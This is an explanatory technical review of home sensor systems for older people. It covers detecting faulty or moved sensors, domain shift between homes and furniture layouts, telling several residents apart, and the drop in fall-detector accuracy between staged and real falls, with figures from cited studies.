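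Difficulty detecting fail-stop faults matters most in older people's homes, because flat batteries, pulled plugs and frozen hubs all make sensors go silent. A working bathroom detector is silent for most of the day, so the model usually predicts silence, and a dead detector matches that prediction. The fault can show only when someone uses the bathroom and the detector doesn't register it. Tureis is best at detecting drift and high noise, but these mainly affect sensors that measure a quantity, and two of the five test homes had no such sensors. A heartbeat, which is a regular signal showing that a sensor is still running, would catch many of the silent sensors that the neural network has difficulty detecting, so a system would do well to use both.

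### How far injected faults resemble real ones

Researchers who inject faults know which sensor they broke and when, and they can test every method on the same faults. But Tureis's test drew the six fault types at random, while in the Virginia homes whole groups of sensors failed together, and these group failures accounted for over half of the lost data. If ten sensors share a failed radio receiver, the model has few healthy sensors left from which to reconstruct their readings.

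The test also contained as many faulty segments as clean ones, but faults are much rarer in a home. Suppose a program finds 95 per cent of faults and wrongly reports a fault in 5 per cent of clean six-hour segments. In such a test, 95 per cent of its reports would be correct. In a home with six detectors that each fail once in two years, a fault occurs about every four months, or once in nearly 500 segments. In that time, the program would raise about 24 false reports, so only about 4 per cent of its reports would be correct. Staff would soon ignore them, as Hnat and colleagues ignored their email alerts.

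The six-hour segments limit what the test can show about speed. Tureis found faulty sensors within minutes on average, whereas ElHady and colleagues' program often needed hours or days. Part of the difference comes from the method. But a fault that takes 12 hours to become detectable would count as a miss in a six-hour segment, so it presumably does not lengthen the average detection time.

Borhani and colleagues assume that the first 600 hours of every recording are free of faults. They could not be sure of this, because nobody had marked faults in these public recordings. ElHady and colleagues, who used a home from the same collection as four of Tureis's five homes, had to delete moments when every sensor fired within a fraction of a second. One door contact in that home never sent a signal in six months. If a sensor is dead throughout the training period, the model learns that it is always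 silent, and the sensor may then look faulty once it is repaired.

A smaller problem is that the test needs 32.5 days of recording from every home, but ElHady and Provost list the recording from the home called HouseA as 14 days long. It is unclear how Borhani and colleagues obtained their figures for that home.

A new installation also needs 600 hours, or 25 days, before it can check itself. If a woman has just come home from hospital, those days may not be typical for her.

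### When the resident changes

A decline in health can disrupt the pattern a system has learned as much as a flat battery can. *Long-term Detection System for Six Kinds of Abnormal Behavior of the Elderly* (Tanaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses home sensors to detect, among other things, when a person has become housebound or spends most of the day in bed. In simulated data covering nine years, it detected over 90 per cent of these changes, with fewer than one false alarm every 50 days. Both conditions reduce the activity that some sensors record. For example, a front-door sensor stops recording activity when the resident no longer goes out, but also when its battery dies.

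Other sensors can often show whether the door contact has failed or the resident has stopped going out. If she still goes shopping, they record nothing for an hour or two at a time, whereas if she has become housebound, those gaps disappear. Detecting this difference takes days of data and a program that looks for it. Tureis compares events only within five minutes, and its test period directly followed its training period, so the test was unlikely to include a gradual change in anyone's health.

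Hiding suspect sensors could make a fall harder to detect. Suppose a woman is lying on her bathroom floor and trying to get up. Her movements set off the bathroom detector minute after minute while every other sensor stays silent. A detector that is stuck on produces the same pattern. If Tureis reported the detector as faulty, it would hide the only sensor that had registered her. The researchers injected sensor faults but no falls, so the test did not measure how often this would happen. A safer design would keep sending the suspect sensor's data to the fall alarm and treat the fault report as a reason to check on her.

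One way to avoid the confusion is to test the hardware without using the resident's behaviour. *Fall-curve* (Chakraborty, Nambi and colleagues, 2018) does this by briefly cutting the power to a sensor and recording how its voltage falls to zero. The shape of that curve is characteristic of the sensor and does not depend on what it is measuring, so a changed shape indicates a fault. On farms, where more than 20 devices ran for over three months, the method identified faults with over 99 per cent accuracy and added less than 0.3 per cent to energy use. Checking readings alone can miss a fault. In one field, a soil sensor with a disconnected wire gave values that looked normal, and the researchers found the problem only by inspecting the sensor in person.

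The researchers did not test this check of a detector's electronics in homes, and manufacturers would have to build it into their devices. It also cannot reveal that a detector faces the wall, because that detector's electronics still work.

Large language models might use wider knowledge to explain a strange reading, for example that a quiet home in August may mean the person is on holiday. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on smart-home records, half of them normal and half with a simulated problem, such as a humidifier that runs while the air gets drier. When the records were sequences of events, GPT-5 found 49 per cent of the problems and wrongly flagged 22 per cent of the normal sequences. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 91 per cent but flagged 78 per cent of the normal ones. The models were also poor at naming the devices responsible, with a best score of 0.365, where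 1 means naming exactly the right devices. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which would probably do better, but few of the simulated problems resembled a flat battery in an older person's home.

### What to do about a known fault

Once a system has identified a faulty sensor, it can keep working, though less well, which engineers call graceful degradation. The simplest approach is to ignore the sensor, as Tureis does, but the effect on performance depends on how much information that sensor provided. *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) measured this effect with body-worn sensors. Scattered gaps and short breaks in the data lowered an ordinary transformer's F1 score by about two points out of 100. Losing a whole device lowered it by nearly six, and losing one type of sensor by more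 than seven. A model designed to handle such losses scored 93.7 with complete data and averaged 91.7 with incomplete data.

A system can also rely on other sensors that cover the same activity. ElHady and Provost describe Idea, a program that recognises daily activities from whichever sensors still work. In recordings from several homes, its accuracy fell by about 0.5 per cent on average with one failed sensor, 1 per cent with three and 3 per cent with seven. Those homes had overlapping sensors for most activities, whereas a home with a single bathroom detector has much less backup if it fails.

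If only the connection has failed, the hub can store the readings and send them later, which is enough for tracking a routine.

The system should also tell carers that data is missing. If the bathroom detector stopped on Tuesday, the report should read "no bathroom data since Tuesday", because "no bathroom visits since Tuesday" would be wrong. The carer then knows that a fall in the bathroom might go unnoticed and can phone more often until someone replaces the battery.

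Some faults, such as the failure of a second motion detector in the hall, can wait for the next routine visit. SMART and Idea both rank repairs by how much each fault harms the recognition of daily activities, and SMART cut repair visits by 55 per cent in simulations based on recorded data. But because these rankings consider only activities, they may give low priority to a bathroom radar that detects falls, which should be repaired first.

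Staff often cannot tell from the readings whether a sensor has failed or the resident needs help. If they assume the battery is flat and book a technician for Thursday, a resident who has fallen may lie on the floor until then, whereas wrongly assuming a fall leads only to an unnecessary phone call. The system should therefore prompt someone to call the resident before arranging a repair, and the caller should ask whether she has been to the bathroom that day.

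## Does a model still work in a different home or after a sensor is moved?

Suppose a cleaner takes a motion detector off the wall and puts it back in another room. The detector still works and sends its regular status signal, but the model still treats its readings as movement in the old room. This is a small case of domain shift, a difference between the data used to train a model and the data it receives in use. Installing the same model in a different home is a much larger shift.

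An on-off sensor sends only an identifier, a time and its new state. The signal's meaning depends on where the sensor is and what happened just before. *DomusFM* (Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a motion detector in a hallway. Its signal probably means that the person has got up if a bedroom detector fired first, or that she has come home if the front door opened first.

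A radar or Wi-Fi receiver picks up the sum of the radio waves that reach it directly and those that arrive by way of the walls, the furniture and the person. Moving the sofa therefore changes the signal, even if the person does exactly what she did before. *A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 200 papers, lists two other causes of domain shift. The signal also varies with people's body size and clothes, and with the antennas and chips in different makes of router.

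### Models that learn one floor plan

Many models for motion and door sensors use only each sensor's identifier, not its location. Suppose detector M7 hangs above the cooker in one home and beside the bed in another. A model trained in the first home would link M7 with cooking and, in the second, report cooking whenever the resident turned over in bed. *MARAuder's Map* (2025) notes that many methods for recognising daily activities neglect the home's physical layout.

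Shi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, measured how much worse a model performs in a different home. They used public recordings from homes with one resident, including two code-named Aruba and Milan (the second has no connection with SERENADE). They mainly measured the share of time that a program labelled with the right activity. They held back whole blocks of 20 days for testing because neighbouring stretches of sensor data are almost identical. A random split would put near-copies of the test data into the training data and make a model look better than it is.

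TDOST, one of the programs they compared, comes from *Layout Agnostic Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2024) and should work in a new home. It turns each sensor signal into a sentence describing the sensor and its surroundings, so the model learns from words instead of sensor identifiers. An installer records the layout once, and the model needs no retraining. In TRACE, the researchers' own method, a conventional program first labels the activity, and a large language model then revises the labels using the time of day, the preceding activities and the resident's usual routine. For example, the routine can help the model decide whether someone sitting at the dining table is eating or working.

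| Training home | Test home | TDOST | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aruba | Aruba | 87% | 86% |
| Milan | Aruba | 28% | 56% |
| Milan | Milan | 15% | 54% |
| Aruba | Milan | 44% | 56% |

In Aruba, TDOST scored 59 points lower and TRACE 30 points lower when trained on a different home. TRACE transferred much better, but it still gave the wrong label for over 40 per cent of the time, which is too often for a report on someone's habits.

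In the bottom half of the table, TDOST oddly did better in Milan after training in Aruba than after training in Milan itself. The extra points probably don't mean that it recognized activities better. When the researchers averaged F1 scores across activities, counting rare ones as much as common ones, TDOST scored only 10 out of 100. A program that answered "sleeping" for most of the day could get a similar pair of results. Shi and colleagues say Milan is hard because sleep and other long activities set off few sensors there.

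TDOST's designers reported much better results. They found that their model, without retraining, matched or beat methods that had labelled data from the new home. Differences in testing may explain part of the gap. *MARAuder's Map* points out that most tests give the model a stretch of data already cut to contain a single activity. In a live system, nobody marks where cooking stops and eating starts, and Shi and colleagues' test was closer to that situation.

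### Describing a sensor by its room and purpose

DomusFM extends the idea of describing sensors by breaking each signal into the room, household item, sensor type, state and time. A small language model converts the words into lists of numbers, which are similar for "stove" and "oven" and very different for "stove" and "bed". A model that has learned to recognise cooking from an oven sensor can therefore apply some of that learning in a home with a stove sensor.

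Training has two stages, and neither needs labelled activities. In the first, the program hides one detail of some signals, such as the room, and the model learns to match the altered sequence with the original. In the second, the program hides whole signals. The model can then learn a specific task, such as recognising activities, using a limited amount of labelled data from the new home.

Fiori and colleagues tested DomusFM on seven public recordings, each time leaving one out of the first two training stages. With 5 per cent of the new home's labelled training data, DomusFM reached F1 scores between 0.38 and 0.89, compared with 0.21 to 0.77 for DeepCASAS, a standard network that learned only from the new home. With 30 per cent, DomusFM reached 0.92 in Milan and 0.91 in Aruba. They also kept the periods when residents were doing something not on the activity list, which most studies discard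 because including them lowers the scores.

These scores are not comparable with those for TRACE. DeepCASAS scored 0.54 in Milan with 5 per cent of the labels in this test, but only 0.16 with nearly all of them in Shi and colleagues' test. Fiori and colleagues scored windows of 30 signals, each sharing 29 with the next. If neighbouring windows were split between the training and test sets, the scores would be too high for every method.

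The labelled 5 per cent was also a random sample of the training windows. In a real installation, the labels would more likely come from the first few days, when the resident may have visitors or be recovering from an illness. A few days of labels would also leave out activities that the resident does only once a fortnight.

All these methods depend on an accurate list of sensors. Fiori and colleagues had to leave out one well-known home because its recording did not include a description of what each sensor was.

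### A detector moved from the hall to the bedroom

When researchers test a model in a new home, they give it the right list of sensors for that home. If someone moves a sensor without reporting it, the list becomes wrong, and describing the sensors in words does not help.

Suppose a woman lives alone with motion detectors in her hall, bedroom, bathroom and kitchen, and a contact sensor on the front door. The hall detector hangs near the front door, and the bedroom detector faces the bedroom door. A decorator takes down the hall detector to paint the hall and leaves it on a bedroom shelf, facing the bed. The hub still lists it as "hall".

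The first errors appear that night. She normally goes to the bathroom twice, and the hall detector fires each time she passes, four times in all. It now fires when she gets out of bed, when she returns and whenever she turns over. If she turns over a dozen times, the hub records 16 signals from the hall. Her daughter's weekly report would show a sharp rise in night-time walking, which could be taken for a sign of dementia.

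Some systems also use the sensors to work out whether anyone is at home. Shi and colleagues' method records the person as out if the last signal came from an entrance sensor and no other sensor responds within three minutes. If the moved detector is listed as an entrance sensor, the woman can turn over in bed at two in the morning, lie still, and be recorded as out. If the system warns her daughter about night-time departures, the daughter gets a call and probably stops trusting the warnings within a week.

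The same error can hide an emergency. If the woman falls beside her bed and lies still, the program again records her as out, and an alarm that ignores inactivity in an empty home will not sound. If she falls in the hall, no detector registers it. The last signal came from the detector by the bedroom door, so an afternoon fall can look like a nap.

Comparing sensors might show that the hall detector has been moved, because it no longer fires when someone walks between the bedroom and the bathroom or when the front door opens. But ElHady and colleagues' program, which uses such patterns, was less reliable at finding moved sensors than silent ones. It might also report the hall detector as dead, and a technician checking remotely would find it online and working.

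Once somebody knows the detector has moved, changing "hall" to "bedroom" on the list takes a minute. Someone must then correct the records since the day of the decorating, and the hall still has no detector. Retraining the model on the new data would make the strange readings look normal but leave the hall uncovered, so it is better to put the detector back.

### Radar when only the furniture changes

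Radar can lose accuracy even if nobody touches the sensor. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Rule-Based, Machine Learning, and Deep Learning in Human Estimation* (Tanaka, Ikeda and Yonemoto, 2025) tested this in a room of 4.9 by 6.9 metres with walls that absorb radio waves. Three men stood or walked about, and five programs estimated whether the room held zero, one, two or three people.

The researchers collected the training data with the room empty, with one to four chairs, with two desks and with a whiteboard. The new arrangement combined three chairs, two desks and the whiteboard, so the training data already included every kind of furniture in it, but not that combination.

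| Program | Counting people, familiar arrangements | Counting people, new arrangement | Detecting whether anyone is there, new arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 98.3% | 62.0% | 98.5% |
| Nearest neighbours (copies the most similar examples) | 83.9% | 63.1% | 98.9% |
| Random forest (combines many decision trees) | 82.6% | 62.9% | 98.7% |
| Support vector machine (draws a boundary between cases) | 77.7% | 64.7% | 98.9% |
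| Hand-written rules | 48.9% | 49.2% | 95.6% |

The neural network was the most accurate in familiar arrangements but lost the most accuracy in unfamiliar ones, 36 points. The paper's abstract gives a largest drop of 21 points, but that figure excludes the network. The hand-written rules, which look for places where the reflection fluctuates as a body breathes or moves, lost no accuracy, but they counted so poorly that their stability is of little use except for detecting presence.

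The presence figures overstate how well the network detects a person who is alone, because they include recordings of two or three people, whom it never missed in the new arrangement. When one person was in the room, it reported nobody in 24 of 400 recordings (6 per cent) and two people in another 163. Older people who live alone are the only person in the room nearly all the time.

The researchers advise using neural networks only where the layout is fairly stable or someone can keep updating the model, and otherwise using the system only to detect presence. That limit is hard to apply to a fall alarm, which has to distinguish a person on the floor from a person in a chair. Real rooms also have walls that reflect, so moving to a new home would have a larger effect than changing the furniture did in this study.

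### Wi-Fi in rooms it has not met

Developers can tackle the same problem at several points in a Wi-Fi system. Wang, Zhang and colleagues sort the methods into four stages:

- Installation: placing several antennas or devices around the room, so that the result depends less on which way the person faces. More devices cost more, and they need synchronising and calibrating.
- Signal processing: using measurements that depend mainly on the body's movement, such as the small change in frequency that a moving person causes.
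- Training: collecting data from many people and rooms, which takes a lot of work, or using training methods that favour features common to all of them.
- Use: adjusting the finished model with a little data from the new home.

*Enabling Versatile Human Sensing Through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these methods in a system called BeamLens. A modern router needs regular reports from each device on how its signal is arriving so that it can aim the signal at that device. BeamLens captures these reports, estimates the direction and delay of the reflections, and removes those that come from walls and furniture. It uses two routers, one with its antennas in a horizontal row and the other with them in a vertical row.

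In a test of BeamLens, eight volunteers performed 12 activities in two laboratories and a corridor. When the training data included all three locations, BeamLens recognised 89.5 to 91.3 per cent of the activities. When the researchers left the test location out of training, it recognised 86.6 to 87.8 per cent. This loss of two to four points is small compared with the drops in the radar test.

The change of room in this test was also smaller than the change a new home would bring. In each room, the researchers kept the same distances between the routers and laptops, and the volunteers stood in the same position relative to them. The training and test data came from the same eight people. In a separate test with an unfamiliar person in familiar rooms, accuracy fell from 90 to 87 per cent, but a new home combines an unfamiliar person with an unfamiliar room. The activities were mostly exercises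 such as squats, lunges and side kicks, and none involved sitting or lying still.

The task was also fairly easy. When the researchers gave the main part of the network random settings and trained only the final layers, it still recognised 82 per cent of the activities. The amount of labelled training data mattered more. BeamLens recognised only 28 per cent of the activities with 1 per cent of the labelled data, and needed half of the data to reach 86 per cent.

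### A second person in the home

A motion detector responds the same way to anyone in the home. Even people who live alone have carers and visitors, so most homes have a second person in them some of the time. *Multi-Resident Data Association in Smart Homes via MDP Modeling and Behavior Cloning* cites a review of 46 health-monitoring studies, of which only a small minority reported any accuracy for detecting several people. The few with ambient sensors mostly tested whether a system could detect presence or tell people apart, rather than how each person was managing at home.

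*Multi-Resident Data Association* tests programs that decide who caused each signal. On each of three public datasets, with up to four people in a session, the better program got 76 to 82 per cent of the signals right. Crediting every signal to one person would have scored 55 to 73 per cent. The scoring is lenient because it is done on 16 signals at a time, and the program can give each person any name as long as it is consistent within those 16.

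Longer stretches of signals were harder, because one mistake can lead to many more. In one session, a resident put a bag on the sofa and went to the bathroom. The sofa sensor has a delay, so it switched off only a second before the bathroom sensor came on. The program assigned the bathroom signal to another resident, probably because nobody could have walked there from the sofa in a second, and it mixed up the two people for most of what followed. On the same dataset, a simpler version of the method scored 91 per cent over very short stretches and 46 per cent over stretches of 128 signals.

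Two people together set off 14 per cent of the signals in one dataset and 9 per cent in another, and the programs attributed 57 to 65 per cent of these shared signals to too few people.

To see how such mistakes would affect a health record, the researchers took eight recorded sessions with two people and calculated how long each person spent on each task. They assumed the program recognised every activity perfectly and could only be wrong about who did it. For most tasks early in the session, the calculated times were off by 7 per cent or less. For many later tasks, they were 20 to 50 per cent too short. In two sessions, one resident spent over five minutes on a task while the other prepared dinner, and the program credited all of that time to the one preparing dinner.

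If a woman in her eighties with early dementia stops cooking and her husband takes over, the kitchen sensors record the same meals as before, which could hide a change the family needs to know about. If one of the couple consistently wore a tag or watch, it would help separate her activity from his.

Moving to another home also affected these programs. After training on sessions from one test home, the program scored 70 per cent in a second home, compared with 77 per cent when it was trained in that second home. When trained in the second home and tested in the first, it scored 77 per cent, but only because it attributed nearly everything to one person.

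### What it costs to adapt a model

Recalibration is easiest when the model uses descriptions of the sensors, because a technician or relative only has to correct the list. A model that uses only sensor identifiers needs new recordings. Tureis, the program that finds faulty sensors, would need another 25 days of data. A radar model needs new recordings when the furniture changes, which families are unlikely to report.

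Labelled examples from the new home help, but someone has to produce them. Lee, Weakley and colleagues (2025), in *RARR*, tried to use only a few. They trained a model on internet recordings of footsteps, showers and similar sounds, then adjusted it with floor-vibration data from one volunteer in a one-bedroom test flat. The model recognised 71 per cent of that person's activities, and 75, 67 and 50 per cent of three other people's. All four were in the same flat, so the study tested the model on new people but not in a new home. The researchers got their labels from cameras and microphones in the flat. In an ordinary home, labels usually have to come from a camera, which the resident may not want, or from a diary, which she may not keep.

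Another approach is continual learning, in which the model keeps updating itself with data from the home. The family does not have to label data, and the model can adapt to a new walking frame, a change of season or a rearranged living room. The danger is that it also adapts to a decline in health and so fails to detect it.

Suppose a woman goes into her kitchen 20 times a day, and the number falls by one every ten days as she becomes frailer. After 100 days she goes in ten times a day. If a system compares each day with the average of the previous 30, the difference never exceeds about 1.5 visits, because that average matches her level about two weeks earlier. A system that sends a warning at a difference of four would therefore never send one. If it instead used the average of her first month, about 18.5 visits a day, as a fixed baseline, it would send the warning on about day 55. Mora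 and colleagues' method for toilet visits avoids part of the problem, because it also tests whether the last 30 counts show a gradual trend.

A fixed baseline is a problem if her first month was not typical. The system would also keep sending warnings after a harmless change, such as a move to a bedroom nearer the kitchen.

Correcting activity labels by routine, as TRACE does, carries a similar risk. The language model treats a label that does not fit the resident's habits as a probable mistake, and it usually is one. But if she starts getting up at three in the morning to cook, the unusual label is correct, and changing it could remove the first sign of confusion from her record.

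One safeguard is to let the system update how it interprets the sensors but keep the older health record unchanged for comparison. Another is to phone the resident before updating, as with a silent sensor, which can show whether a detector was moved or the resident's health changed. A moved detector usually changes one sensor's pattern overnight, while frailty tends to show up gradually and in several rooms. But a stroke can also change everything overnight.

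## Do detectors trained on staged falls catch real ones?

Developers usually train fall detectors on staged falls, in which volunteers drop onto a mat on request, but in a home the detector has to recognise accidental falls. This difference can create a domain shift even if nobody moves the sensor or the furniture.

Developers stage falls because real ones rarely happen while a sensor is recording. Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, estimated that capturing 100 real falls would take about 100,000 days of monitoring, or 300 person-years. If a sensor's battery lasts ten days, that would require charging and refitting sensors 10,000 times.

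According to Klenk, Schwickert and colleagues (2016), in *The FARSEEING real-world fall repository*, older people living in the community may fall only 0.3 times a year, and high-risk patients more than three times. Even at the higher rate, recording 100 falls would take about 12,000 days of wearing a sensor. This is why most recordings of real falls come from patients with conditions such as Parkinson's disease. FARSEEING, a European project, built the largest collection of these recordings, and most of the evidence below depends on it.

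### How a staged fall differs

Volunteers who stage falls are nearly always young and healthy, because asking a frail person to fall would be dangerous. In the experiment reported in *An Unobtrusive Fall Detection and Alerting System*, nobody was over 45 and a sponge cushion softened the landing. The paper states that the recorded accelerations could not match those of a real fall onto a hard floor.

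A volunteer also knows that the fall is coming. Islam, Al-Hammouri and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Biomechanical and Spatio-Temporal Features for Fall Prediction*, warn that a model can learn "intent-to-fall" cues, the small preparations people make before they fall. *Improving Fall Detection Using an On-Wrist Wearable Accelerometer* describes three volunteers whose movements were noticeably slow, apparently out of fear.

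*On the Heterogeneity of Existing Repositories of Movements* (Casilari, Santoyo-Ramón and Cano-García, 2020) summarises a comparison of real backward falls by four older people with staged ones by 18 young volunteers. The real falls were jerkier, probably because the older people were trying to break their fall. A second comparison, by Kangas and colleagues, found that real and staged falls followed a similar pattern but differed in timing and in the force of the impact. The first comparison included only four older people and the second only five real falls, so neither can show how common these differences are.

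Real falls also end in more ways than staged ones. In nine of the 32 real falls that Bagalà and colleagues recorded, the person hit a wall, locker, bed, sofa or desk before or instead of the floor.

### The first warning, in 2012

Bagalà and colleagues tested 13 published methods on 29 of these falls, leaving out three because the sensor had cut off the peaks of the signal. All the methods use an accelerometer on the waist or trunk, which measures acceleration in units of g and reads 1 g when the wearer stands still. Most look for a sequence of events, such as a dip in the signal as the body drops, a spike on impact and then a lying position. Their developers had mostly reported that they caught between 76 and 100 per cent of staged falls.

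The 13 methods detected an average of 57 per cent of the 29 real falls. That average includes two methods whose thresholds the researchers had set from the same falls so that they would catch every one. Those two were useless in practice, because they also classified more than four-fifths of the active minutes as falls. The paper's accuracy figures imply that the other 11 methods caught 49 per cent on average.

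The best of the other methods caught 24 of the 29 real falls, though it had scored perfectly on its developers' staged falls. It missed falls with a weak impact, such as those onto a bed or against a wall. Several others missed falls at their last step, which checked whether the person was lying flat, because some people landed on their knees or buttocks, or against a table. Each extra condition made a method more cautious about raising an alarm, but also more likely to miss a real fall.

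Nearly all of these falls came from nine people in studies of progressive supranuclear palsy, a rare disease that resembles Parkinson's and impairs balance. Their average age was 66. The researchers thought their conclusions might apply to older people in general, but 29 falls from so few patients were not enough to show that.

Complete devices did worse in later tests. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* (Palmerini, Klenk and colleagues, 2020) cites a wearable detector that caught 94 per cent of staged falls, according to its manufacturer, but only 25 per cent of real ones when 18 people used it. A pendant worn by 62 nursing-home residents caught 19 per cent of real falls. *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 22 articles with real-world tests and concluded that systems developed on simulated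 falls do poorly on real data.

Two studies, however, suggest that detectors trained on staged falls can catch real ones. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* reports that a classifier trained on laboratory falls caught eight of ten real falls by older people. The researchers had based their staged falls on the most common circumstances of real ones, which may have helped. With only ten falls, though, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. *Support Vector Machine Classifiers Show High Generalizability in Automatic Fall Detection* tested classifiers trained on staged falls on 15 real falls from the FARSEEING dataset and concludes that they generalise well.

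Detectors are still tested on staged falls. *The technological frontier in fall management for older adults with dementia*, a review from November 2026, found that most wearable systems for people with dementia had been validated on falls acted out by healthy volunteers. Two of those systems scored 100 per cent.

### Six modern methods on 150 real falls

*Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, August 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far. The researchers trained six methods on FallAllD, a public collection of staged movements, using 465 falls by 14 people who wore a sensor at the waist. They tested each method on other staged falls and then, without any adjustment, on 150 real falls from FARSEEING by 54 people who wore a sensor on the lower back.

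Each real recording lasts 20 minutes and contains one fall. The methods examined it in three-second windows, each starting one second after the last, with no information about when the fall occurred. An alarm counted as correct if its window overlapped the period from three seconds before the impact to 20 seconds after it.

The main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity. Precision is the share of alarms that were real falls. Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of falls that set off an alarm.

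F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity)

When precision and recall differ, the F1 score is closer to the lower one than their ordinary average is. For a detector with a precision of 0.85 that catches only 24 per cent of falls (a recall of 0.24), the ordinary average is about 0.55 but the F1 score is 0.37.

| Method | F1, staged falls | F1, real falls | Sensitivity, staged | Sensitivity, real | Precision, real |
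|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FallLM | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| QUANT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| MrSQM | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| MiniRocket | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Mantis | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| WEASEL | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

Five of the six methods scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on staged falls but between 0.37 and 0.62 on real ones. Their ranking also changed. Mantis, a general-purpose model pre-trained on other measurements taken over time, was the best on staged falls but among the weaker methods on real ones, where it missed 63 per cent of falls.

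Sensitivity dropped sharply in four of the methods, while precision stayed fairly high. Aderinola and colleagues explain that these methods had learned the detailed shape of a staged fall, so they detected only the real falls that most resembled one. Such a detector would seem trustworthy to a family, because its alarms would usually be right and its log would not show the falls it missed.

### Why impact transferred, and what it missed

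FallLM, the researchers' own method, lost the least. It reduces each three-second window to five symbols. Three describe the rough shape of the movement, one for each second. The fourth gives the peak acceleration as low (under 1.8 g, typical of walking), medium (1.8 to 2.5 g) or high (above 2.5 g), and the fifth compares the peak with the rest of the window. A simple statistical model then identifies which combinations indicate a fall.

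An acceleration of 2.5 g is the same in a laboratory as in a bedroom. Aderinola and colleagues tested whether this was what helped. When they removed the two impact symbols, the F1 score on real falls dropped from 0.67 to 0.42, mainly because of false alarms. When they replaced the three broad levels with 12 narrow ones fitted to the staged data, the score rose on staged falls but dropped to 0.46 on real ones, because too few real impacts matched the narrow levels.

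Relying on impact also limits the method. In the model trained on staged falls, the 20 patterns that most strongly indicated a fall all included a high impact, while in a model trained on real falls, some included a medium one. The model trained on staged falls therefore missed softer falls, and it failed to detect a third of all real falls. Palmerini and colleagues found that the gentlest of 143 FARSEEING falls peaked at 1.6 g, which FallLM would put in the same class as walking. An older woman sliding down the side of her bed could easily produce a similar signal. *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices* (Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) reports that detectors on phones and watches also struggle with soft falls.

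FallLM's real-world score of 0.67 is not clearly better than QUANT's 0.62, because FallLM's score varied by about 0.09 between groups of test subjects. It also had less room to drop, since it was the lowest of the six on staged falls.

Equipment may explain part of the drop for all the methods. Palmerini and colleagues note that 127 of their 143 FARSEEING falls came from sensors that could record no more than 2 g in any direction, so the peaks of hard impacts were lost. If the FallAllD sensors had a wider range, some real falls would look softer than staged ones because of the sensors. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from differences between how people fall when acting and when falling for real.

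### What real training data recover

Accelerometers can detect real falls much better than these figures suggest. When Aderinola and colleagues trained the same methods on FARSEEING falls and tested them on other people in that collection, Mantis scored 0.83, QUANT 0.82, WEASEL 0.81 and MiniRocket 0.80. WEASEL's score more than doubled. FallLM did not improve, scoring 0.64, because its few symbols could not separate medium-impact falls from vigorous everyday movement.

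The methods came close to their best scores with about 28 to 56 of the 112 real training falls. For the four best methods, training on a few dozen real falls therefore worked better than training on several hundred staged ones. With only two real falls, FallLM scored about 0.35 and the other methods achieved little or nothing.

Earlier work by the same group supports the result. Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues (2025), in *costream*, set aside nine people with 21 falls between them before development began. QUANT, trained on the remaining people and using a threshold fixed in advance, caught 19 of the 21 falls and raised four false alarms. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis* reports that a detector built on real falls reached a sensitivity of 92 per cent in a separate group of patients with the disease. Its data contained just 270 seconds of falling.

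These scores come from people much like those in the training data. The FARSEEING patients wore similar sensors in the same position and mostly had a high risk of falling, so a score of 0.8 may not hold for a healthier woman who wears a pendant. Palmerini and colleagues found that a method which had caught 80 per cent of real falls in its developers' own test caught 30 per cent in FARSEEING. The recordings also contain a fall every 20 minutes, whereas in ordinary life months can pass without one, and a detector can raise many false alarms in that time.

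### Falls on video

Cameras show the same pattern. In *OmniFall*, Schneider, Marinov and colleagues (2025) combined eight public collections of staged falls, with 101 people and 29 camera positions, and relabelled every frame in the same way. They took 818 clips of real falls from a public collection of accident videos. They then trained a video model with 87 million parameters separately on each of seven staged collections, and tested it on unseen footage from the same collection and on the accident clips.

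When tested on footage from the collection it was trained on, the model had an F1 score for recognising a fall that ranged from 0.73 to a perfect 1.00. On the accident clips, its score ranged from 0.14 to 0.59. The model trained on the Le2i collection scored 1.00 on Le2i footage but 0.59 on the accident clips. When trained on EDF, it dropped from 1.00 to 0.25. Even when trained on CMDFall, the largest collection, with 50 people and seven cameras, it dropped from 0.93 to 0.52.

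Schneider and colleagues also scored the "fallen" state, in which the person is already on the floor. Detecting this state matters more for rescue, because a system that misses the fall itself can still raise an alarm if it recognises someone who cannot get up. After training on CMDFall, the score for this state dropped from 0.91 to 0.17. Staged footage is poor training data for detecting it because the actors get up right after landing.

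More varied training data recovered part of the loss. The researchers generated 12,000 five-second clips with a video model, varying the person's age and build, the room, the camera angle and the type of fall. In many of the clips, the person stays on the floor.

| Training data | Falls, F1 on accident clips | Person on the floor, F1 on accident clips |
|---|---|---|
| CMDFall alone | 0.52 | 0.17 |
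| Eight staged collections | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Generated clips | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| Staged and generated | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Staged, generated and about 80 real accident clips | 0.76 | 0.54 |

The eight staged collections together had only slightly more footage than CMDFall, counting all camera views, so the gain came mainly from variety. As with the accelerometers, a small amount of real data then helped a lot. Adding about 80 real clips raised the score for falls by ten points, almost as much as all the earlier additions combined.

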